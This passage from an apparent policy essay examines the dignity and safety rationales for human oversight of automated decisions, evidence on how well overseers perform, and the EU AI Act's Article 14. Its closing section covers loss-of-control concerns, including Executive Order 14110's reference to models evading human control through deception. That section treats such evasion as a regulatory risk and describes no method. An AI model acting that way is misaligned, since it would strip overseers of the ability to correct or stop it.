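2. Only someone who can understand the person's situation and answer for the judgement can give this consideration.
3. A machine can't do this.
4. So a human being must make serious judgements about people.

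The argument draws on a European constitutional tradition. Celeste and De Gregorio note that the constitution of Bremen, a German state, places human beings above technology and machines. In 1983 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law, relying partly on human dignity. It warned that officials could combine scattered data into a nearly complete personality profile that the person could not adequately check. In 2006 the same court overturned a provision that let the state shoot down hijacked planes. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, quotes the court's objection to treating people as objects. Neither case concerned automated decisions, but critics of such decisions also object that they treat people as objects.

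According to Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, European law created a right to a human in the loop to protect dignity, while American law promoted full automation and celebrated computers as fair and objective. One exception is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score could not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community.

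The British computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a more specific version of premise 2 in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). He defends *individual justice*, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. His earlier *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought some human behaviour could not be described correctly in general terms. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. A program trained on past claims generalises by design, and if it is given more facts about the housing claimant, it only compares her with a smaller group of similar people.

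Premise 3 is becoming harder to defend because a language model can now take in a claimant's story and reply with fluent reasons. The premise therefore depends increasingly on whether a machine can answer for a decision. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a reason to think it can't. According to Jotwell's review of their work, anyone who dispenses justice in a democracy must also be someone to whom the law could apply. A judge could one day be a defendant, and a benefits official could lose her job and need benefits. This argument would hold however capable machines became, but it doesn't explain why being subject to the same law should matter for a routine decision about a parking permit.

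Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish two forms of the dignitary argument. In the strong form, the mere presence of a human makes a decision more humane. In the weaker form, which they find more palatable, the human has to do something useful for the person, such as consider unusual circumstances or allow a challenge. The weaker form is easier to defend, but it depends partly on evidence that officials actually do such things.

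### Huq's objections and the replies

Huq examines possible grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none justifies a general right. He concentrates on decisions the state makes in large numbers, such as those on welfare and bail. Like Bygrave, he accepts that no automated system is free of human involvement, so he thinks the right makes sense only as a right to have a person step in after the machine has classified someone.

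Huq doubts that people are treated with more respect when a human decides. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, whereas a machine won't judge her that way. A defendant may also find a court as baffling as an algorithm. Huq thinks that wanting to deal with a person for its own sake may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that public preferences for human decisions may fade over time.

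The hardest case Huq raises for his own position is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee checked the result and found the mistake. Huq argues against guaranteeing everyone such a review because people with false stories would appeal too, and officials can't reliably tell them from the Catherine Taylors. Wealthier and better-informed people would probably appeal more often, and each undeserved success could take a flat from someone who needs it. He would rather correct the data and test the whole system, and he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

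He also rejects the claim that only humans treat people as individuals, because machines can use individual evidence and humans generalise all the time. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) supports the point about humans by finding that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This weakens any claim that human judges already deliver individual justice. It is weaker evidence against Binns, who argues that human judgement is necessary for individual justice, not that it is always enough. Binns also warns that people may get unequal access to individual justice.

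Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about human beings involve emotional and moral considerations. They think people overlook these when they argue that humans decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. Huq concedes part of this, because he considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component. His position leaves room for a human judge in many trials, so he disagrees with the dignitary view mainly about high-volume predictions.

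Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems. This seems the better answer to Taylor's case, because an audit that improves the background check next year won't house her now. Huq also accepts that individual reviews might help reveal systemic faults. But his point about the harm from mistaken appeals still applies, so the case for such a right is stronger when a wrong refusal does much more damage than a wrong approval.

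A right to a human decision might also gain legal recognition without overcoming Huq's objections. Shany (2023) assesses it by the justifications that have supported new human rights in the past: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Huq's arguments address the moral claims and the analysis of the problem, but do little to prevent broad political support.

### The argument from safety

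The safety argument looks simpler, but it needs a premise that people often leave out:

1. AI systems make errors, and some of these errors harm people.
2. People who supervise a system can catch some errors and correct them, or stop the system in time.
3. Their interventions prevent more harm than they cause.
4. So requiring supervision reduces harm.

The third premise is factual, and it may be true of some systems but not others. Michigan's experience with MIDAS, software that accused people of unemployment fraud, seems to support it. Crootof and colleagues report an audit that found 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewed them. This wasn't an experiment, and the two groups of cases may have differed. Even with human review, the error rate was still terrible. The state later agreed to involve a person in every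 fraud determination.

Huq cites evidence on the other side. In one study, probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall. He also points to American federal sentencing, where judges gained more freedom in 2005 to depart from fixed guidelines. A later study found that the differences between judges had doubled, so that a defendant assigned by chance to a harsh judge could receive six months more. The sentencing evidence is weaker because the guidelines were not AI and, as Huq acknowledges, a difference between sentences doesn't prove that either is wrong.

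These findings are compatible. MIDAS was so inaccurate that even a mediocre reviewer could improve on it, whereas someone reviewing a good prediction tool has few errors to fix and could change many correct results to wrong ones. Anyone who relies on the safety rationale therefore has to measure how supervisors affect a particular system's results, though the strong form of the dignity rationale does not depend on that measurement.

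### Three difficult cases

Suppose a machine judges housing claims more accurately than any official, getting 20 out of 1,000 wrong. An official who reviews them all corrects 10 of the errors but reverses 30 correct results, leaving 40 wrong decisions. If the reason for requiring a human is safety, the official should stop reviewing individual claims. Someone should still monitor the error rate and be able to stop the system, because a change in the law or the housing market could make it much less accurate.

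Defenders of the dignity rationale would keep the official, but they have to explain why 20 more people should receive a wrong decision. One compromise is to let the official hear claimants and correct factual errors, but not replace the machine's assessment. That would have helped Catherine Taylor, though it gives up most of what Binns means by individual justice.

The dignity argument is more persuasive in criminal punishment. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that concerns about accuracy and fairness miss a deeper wrong, the violation of a person's right to be treated as an individual. Parental neglect or domestic violence can raise a person's risk score. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, warns that algorithms may treat people as predestined to commit crime, an objection that more accurate scores would not answer.

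The second case is an official who always agrees with the machine. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada that could encourage this. AI would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence in an unemployment case and recommend a ruling. A human referee would sign or revise it, and the employment department would investigate any disagreement. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. Investigating disagreements could expose faults in the software, but it could also make agreement the easier choice for a busy referee.

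A referee who always agrees with the machine lets every error through, so the review prevents no harm. Under the dignitary rationale, the review can still have value, because a referee who listens to each claimant and thinks about the case has given her consideration, even if the conclusion always matches the machine's. Five minutes leaves little room for that. The referee's signature may even mislead a claimant by making the ruling more acceptable to her when no one has considered her case. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which greater AI involvement made legal decisions seem less legitimate, although the source of the data mattered far more.

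The third case is a hypothetical museum gate that refuses a visitor and displays "low trust score" to everyone in the queue. She gets a free ticket from the desk a minute later, so she has lost almost nothing, but she has been humiliated. The safety rationale barely applies unless humiliation counts as a harm. It could count under the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights, including dignity. But the gate would probably not be a high-risk system, and supervision would help only if someone intervened before the message appeared.

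The dignitary rationale readily identifies the wrong but doesn't necessarily provide the right remedy. A guard who loudly announced the same thing would be no better, as Huq's objection suggests. A private message might help more. Another solution comes from humanitarian aid, where refusals can cause serious harm. Under the rule in *AllotNet* (2026), a system that ranks households may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The museum's gate could likewise direct doubtful cases to the desk, where a person would decide and could explain a refusal.

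### What each rationale would require

A law based on dignity would give the affected person a hearing and reasons from someone with the power to change the decision. The person could insist on this in court even if the system was working perfectly. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) takes this approach to areas such as credit, healthcare, employment and criminal justice, where it calls for humans to keep the "final say or review". The choice between final say and review matters because a review may come too late. If the housing office's computer refuses the woman's claim and an official reviews it a month later, she may have spent that month homeless.

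People value human decisions partly for the decision-maker's experience. Participants in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) wanted humans to consider complicated personal histories and "grey areas" in decisions about prison, jobs and mortgages. Giving reasons, however, doesn't always require a human. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) published a proposal to give people in Britain a right to reasons for a lender's adverse credit decision, whether a person or a machine made it. American law already requires creditors to give specific reasons. A right to reasons protects an applicant from an unexplained refusal by a human, but a right to a human decision would not.

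A law based on safety would require monitoring, competent supervisors and a stop function, and a regulator could enforce these duties without waiting for a complaint. The law would also require evidence that the supervision worked, and allow another safeguard to replace it if that worked better. An automatic speed limit, for example, might protect passengers better than a tired supervisor, but it would be odd to replace a judge on the same grounds.

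*The Right to a Human Decision* (Jeremias Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed at all its purposes, from accuracy to dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to support human agency through involvement "before, after, and above the loop". In recruitment, this could mean that staff help choose the software's criteria before an employer uses it, applicants can challenge its results, and managers answer for the whole system. That would serve both dignity and safety better than having a recruiter approve each result, but a rejected applicant might still never speak to anyone who had considered her application.

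### Which laws rest on which rationale

Most laws have more than one rationale but emphasize one. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that scholars often present human oversight as a way to preserve autonomy, as the 2019 ethics guidelines did. Article 14(2) of the AI Act instead gives risk prevention as the aim and doesn't mention autonomy, though the non-binding recital 27 mentions both autonomy and dignity.

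Corrêa and colleagues think oversight could also support fairness by reducing bias, making someone accountable and bringing empathy into decisions. They give the example of a teacher who learns that a failing student has been caring for siblings and offers more time. They find that the Act does not fully support these aims, partly because it does not specify how long oversight should last and lacks provisions on oversight by organisations.

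| Text | Main rationale | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Dignitary | Judges may not rely on an automated profile, however accurate |
| Data Protection Directive, 1995 | Dignitary | The Commission wanted people to keep some influence over decisions about them |
| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Dignitary | People can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision |
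| Parliament's robotics resolution, 2017 | Mainly safety | It asks for kill switches and human control over machines |
| Updated Convention 108, 2018 | Dignitary | It adds a right on automated decisions and mentions dignity in its preamble |
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Both | Oversight follows from autonomy but must also prevent harm |
| AI Act, Article 14, 2024 | Safety | Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks |
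| AI Act, Article 86, 2024 | Dignitary | Affected people can ask for an explanation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, 2025 | Dignitary, but weaker | It permits most automated decisions and gives people ways to respond |

The data protection rules also rest partly on safety. The Tricot report and the Commission's 1992 notes both expressed concern that officials would trust computers too much. The two-person rule for biometric matches in Article 14 could be based on either dignity or safety. It would be a safety rule if lawmakers were worried about unequal error rates, as Crootof and colleagues suggest they may have been. Facial recognition has made more mistakes with Black women than with white men.

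The British reform keeps the safeguards meant to protect dignity but drops most of the ban that used to accompany them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that the 2025 Act allows solely automated decisions by default unless they use special categories of data, such as health data. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lender can therefore let a computer refuse a loan without first finding an exception, but must provide a person if the applicant asks for one. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), human review in UK data protection law helps determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and is also a task that organisations must perform to comply.

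### Other reasons to involve a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play. Correcting errors and acting as a backstop when a system fails belong to the safety rationale. Justifying decisions and protecting dignity belong mainly to the dignitary one. The remaining five have other purposes:

- *Accountability*: someone bears legal or moral responsibility for the result, as a military commander does for an attack. An organisation can also use this person as a scapegoat.
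- *Stand-in*: the person serves as proof that the organisation has done something, or represents human values in the process.
- *Friction*: the person slows the system down. Huq suggests, for instance, that requiring a human role in drone strikes might keep their number from growing rapidly.
- *Warm body*: the requirement preserves somebody's job.
- *Interface*: the person connects the system to its users, like a clerk who helps a claimant understand a computer's questions.

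One person can fill several of these roles, but they can conflict. For example, a slow reviewer adds useful friction before a drone strike but is a poor backstop when a car is about to crash. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify which role they want the human to play, so no one can judge whether a rule has worked. Article 14 of the AI Act at least states an aim that researchers can test.

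## Whether a required overseer protects anyone

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight in order to reduce risk, so the requirement fails at its purpose if overseers prevent little harm, even if people have other reasons to want a human involved. Critics say oversight rules make officials and the public feel safer even though overseers can't do what the rules require. They also say the overseer is wrongly blamed when the system fails. Either problem can occur without the other. An overseer who catches 19 out of 20 dangerous errors protects people well but may still lose their job over the twentieth, while a useless one may escape blame for years because nobody notices the errors.

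### False assurance

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial American tools that score criminal defendants or predict child neglect. He sorted them by what they ask of the human:

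- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. A Canadian directive, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's decision will have a high impact.
- Seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green includes the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act here.

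Green argues that none of these approaches works. Rules on "solely" automated decisions miss most controversial cases, because a person usually makes the final decision, and an agency can avoid the rules by adding a token reviewer. Discretion helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, but police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

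Under the documents that call for "meaningful" involvement, the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that judges can already disagree, and that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. An algorithm can also change what people consider important. In simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors.

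Green concludes from this that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. His best example is the 2016 Wisconsin case, in which the court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. The Austrian employment service similarly praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

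The evidence for poor oversight is stronger than the evidence for this last step. Green shows that officials defend their algorithms by pointing to human oversight, but they might have adopted the same algorithms without it. He also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His definition of human oversight includes only a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result. It excludes monitoring error rates over several months, though Article 14 covers that too.

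### Misplaced blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The
 phrase comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology rather than the person.

Her first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and a worker had left valves on the backup supply closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had to infer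 the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They therefore thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming "human error". A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

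In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the plane crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot could not work without the sensors, so the pilots had to take over, without the software that normally prevents a stall. One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pointing it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed while the other pulled. The nose then rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

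The French investigators listed several causes, including the sensors and the pilots' training, while American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already begun to replace this type of sensor because of icing, but the aircraft still had the old ones. Elish adds that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So under these rules, if the handover is the problem, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. She does not object to automation as such, and notes that it has made flying much safer.

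Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error, so the technician gave another. The press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could hardly have known about it. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it. A stop button makes them appear to have had that chance, whether or not they had time to use it.

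Elish finished her article before the most recent case in it was resolved. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic brakes, which would probably have stopped it in time. The employee behind the wheel was looking down, and police thought she had been streaming a television programme. Within days the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. If the police were right, she had neglected her job, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job that meant watching a car drive itself for hours, and had disabled brakes that did not depend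 on her attention.

Green describes another case, from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the police officers. The police chief said in 2021 that the technology had not failed and that the investigation had been "sloppy", and the detective and the commanding officer were disciplined. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers because they chose to use the system. That seems right, though the detective was also more careless to rely on a match when the error rate was so high.

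### Experiments with professional overseers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could keep or pay back borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict how each applicant had done. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used them and favoured men and Germans.

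In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each judged 12 pairs of applicants, choosing whom to hire or lend to in each pair. 460 of the professionals worked alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told those with a model which kind it was and showed them how it graded each characteristic. All the professionals were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants had actually performed.

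The professionals followed the fair models no more often than the discriminatory ones. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, but on average those with AI earned no more than those without it.

The advice still affected whom the professionals chose. When they worked alone, they favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was *algorithm aversion* (a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate) rather than automation bias. Overseers can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, so a high override rate is poor evidence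 that oversight works.

The experiment was simpler than real recruitment because the professionals never met the applicants, had little money at stake and got no feedback on their choices. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

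*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Working together tended to reduce performance in making decisions and improve it in creating content, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

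Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists, despite the possible improvement in that last result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up that updates automatically, includes many more experiments. People with AI still beat people alone, by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the team fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges for this figure and the 2024 result overlap, so it doesn't show that teams are getting worse. Results also vary widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

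In most of these experiments, people use AI advice to do a task well. An overseer has a different job, to prevent harm. Oversight could slightly lower average accuracy and still stop the few errors that would ruin someone's life. The experiments therefore count most directly against oversight that people justify as a way to improve accuracy.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

The 2024 results depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combining the two improved on the human by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), working with the AI raised the human's accuracy from 55 to 69 per cent, but the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more reviewers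 will be overseeing systems that would do better without them.

The imaginary official who reviewed housing claims spoiled more results than they corrected. In general, a reviewer who catches a share *d* of a system's errors and wrongly reverses a share *f* of its correct results reduces the number of mistakes only if the system's error rate is above *f* / (*d* + *f*). For a reviewer who catches half of the errors and reverses 2 per cent of the correct results, that threshold is just under 4 per cent.

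This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the threshold falls to about 0.4 per cent. Reviewing a very accurate system can therefore still make sense when its errors are serious and wrongful reversals do little harm.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study in which recruiters with a better AI were less careful and performed worse when evaluating CVs than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In a 2023 study, radiologists judged roughly 80 per cent of mammograms correctly, but only 20 to 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

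Green explains the underlying difficulty using Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation". Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask those people to check the machine. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one, and people who no longer do the task lose the skill they need to check the machine's work.

### Conditions for effective oversight

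Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk reliably. The overseer needs *causal power*, meaning the ability to make a real difference, and *epistemic access*, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it. The overseer also needs *self-control*, which includes the ability to stay attentive, and *fitting intentions*, meaning the desire to reduce the risk.

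These conditions help explain the failures above. The operators at Three Mile Island could switch the pumps on or off but lacked epistemic access, because the information in the control room was misleading. The Uber driver had brakes and a view of the road, but her job made it hard to stay attentive. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had full power to decide, but some of them would have put their employer's wishes before fairness. Training in how the software works would not have changed that. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) suggests exercises in moral judgement, which have been tried in three small pilot studies.

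Sterz and colleagues also argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. This partly answers Elish, because an overseer who could not have known about a fault, or could not have acted on it, does not deserve the blame.

They also describe a way to divide the work so that a person doesn't have to check every case. The machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose from all possible answers. But because people see only the cases with several answers, they can't catch the error when the machine proposes a single wrong one.

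### Evidence before deployment

Green proposes *institutional oversight* rather than letting algorithms run without human overseers. A public agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first check whether governments should rule out the use altogether, as Green believes they should for predictive policing. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions mostly by itself. People would decide alone if the algorithm was unreliable and the decision needed a lot of discretion. If only one of those conditions held, people would also decide alone, unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

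If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to show that they could do so. Researchers would run quick, cheap experiments with laypeople, and then experiments with the officials who would do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how officials used the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before adoption. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

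The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place and makes it harder for agency leaders to blame a clerk for a system they chose. But voters may approve a harsh or inaccurate system, and the proposal covers only governments, so it would not help someone rejected by a private employer. Article 27 of the AI Act contains a weaker version. Before using most listed systems, public bodies and some companies must assess the effect on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures, but they don't have to show that the measures work or seek public approval.

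### Testing compliance by performance

Regulators will also need a way to check oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias. In an empirical test, researchers measure whether overseers monitoring the system for a set time detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override it correctly.

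Checklists for Article 14 are already appearing. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which covers recruitment software built on large language models, lists questions such as who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place and what information the overseer receives for each decision. Being unable to answer these is a serious problem for a company, but its overseers may still miss most errors even if it can answer them all.

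Measuring performance gives better evidence but is harder to do. Langer and colleagues warn that it takes time and expertise, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment when the answers are unclear. It would be safer to base the decision to run an experiment on the possible harm, because a careless company can give very clear answers to a checklist.

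Fairness is particularly hard to test because people disagree about what counts as an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a practical starting point, using the example of software that scores recorded job interviews. Before designing the oversight, the hiring company writes down the task, the risks and the outcomes that matter, such as unfair discrimination and how well its new hires perform, so that it at least has something to measure.

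### Why awareness of automation bias falls short

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14's awareness duty is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. The drafting history does not explain why legislators chose only automation bias. Article 14 does not name algorithm aversion, although it was the larger problem in the Commission's experiment. A provider that warns overseers too strongly about trusting the machine could make algorithm aversion worse.

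The duty also falls mainly on the wrong party, the provider. Automation bias depends partly on the screen and instructions, which the provider controls, but also on tiredness, workload, training and whether people answer for their decisions, which are mostly up to the deployer. Article 26 doesn't mention the bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers' duty to provide competence, training and support should cover it. Some measures, such as giving people fewer cases, reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

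A breach would be difficult to prove. One bad decision doesn't show that an overseer was biased, and repeating the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine time stamps for signs that overseers had stopped paying attention. Even then, the court may not know what the right decision was. Suppose a provider's rule says the share of women invited to interview must be at least 80 per cent of the share of men, and the software invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The result is 75 per cent, which fails the rule. But EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed ratio, so an overseer who accepts the result has not necessarily deferred to the machine.

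Providers may treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning that changes nothing should not be enough, because Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people interact with AI, including research on other biases. The requirements could then change with the evidence, though companies would be less certain about what to do.

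### Which criticisms apply to Article 14

The criticism that human overseers merely rubber-stamp a system's decisions applies mainly to people who are overseers in name only. Someone who can't override a system or doesn't understand its output does not meet the description of an overseer in Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act.

Green's argument that human oversight can legitimise bad systems is partly right. A provider can't lawfully use oversight to excuse a poor system, since the Act's other requirements still apply. But where providers check their own compliance, a convincing description of human oversight could make weak test results look acceptable.

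His complaint about missing evidence is much harder to answer. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do and assumes that people with those abilities will reduce risk. The professionals in the Commission's experiment could reject any recommendation, knew whether the model used gender and nationality, and saw an explanation of each grade. The generic model still led them to discriminate. Only the word "effectively" gives a regulator grounds to demand better results. A provider can reply that Article 14 requires only that effective oversight be possible, but that reply becomes implausible if trained overseers consistently fail in tests.

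The finding that people can make a good system worse is an objection to reviewing every case, but Article 14 doesn't generally require such review. A deployer can instead have someone watch the overall error rate and intervene rarely. The two-person rule for biometric matches also avoids much of the problem, because the reviewers can only block action on a match. Their mistakes may let a suspect go, but can't cause the arrest of someone the system did not match. This arrangement is sensible when a wrongful arrest is the worse error, although police may be exempt from the rule.

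Elish's criticism applies to Article 14 even when oversight works well. The article gives the provider duties, and the records the provider must keep could show that an overseer never had a fair chance to prevent an accident. But the article does not limit the overseer's liability, and an employer could use the same records to argue that its employee had training, a stop button and a written warning about automation bias, and should have known better.

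## How loss of control entered legislation

Article 14 only works if a system stops when its overseer tells it to. Since 2023, lawmakers have also written rules for AI models that might not stop. Their concern is *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The rules mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which these laws usually identify by the amount of computing used to train them. Parliament's legal affairs committee cut a warning about loss of control from its robotics resolution in 2017, and the EU's expert group shortened its own warning in 2019. By the end of 2025, the term appeared in a European code of practice and a Californian statute.

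### The campaign of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. One of its questions was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

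No company paused, and no government required one to. The letter was about a whole society losing control of its future, which no inspector can test for. The legal texts that followed mostly address a much narrower problem, a developer losing control of a model. The letter's original phrase eventually reached a bill. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes it among the reasons for prohibiting the construction of AI data centres.

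The British government then held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, with a session on losing control of frontier AI. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that warned of substantial risks from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *Alignment* means that a model does what people want it to do. The declaration was not legally binding and did not define "issues of control", but it gave legislators a phrase that rival governments had already accepted.

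### The American order of October 2023

President Joe Biden had signed the first of the legal definitions two days before the summit. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such risks were helping people make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

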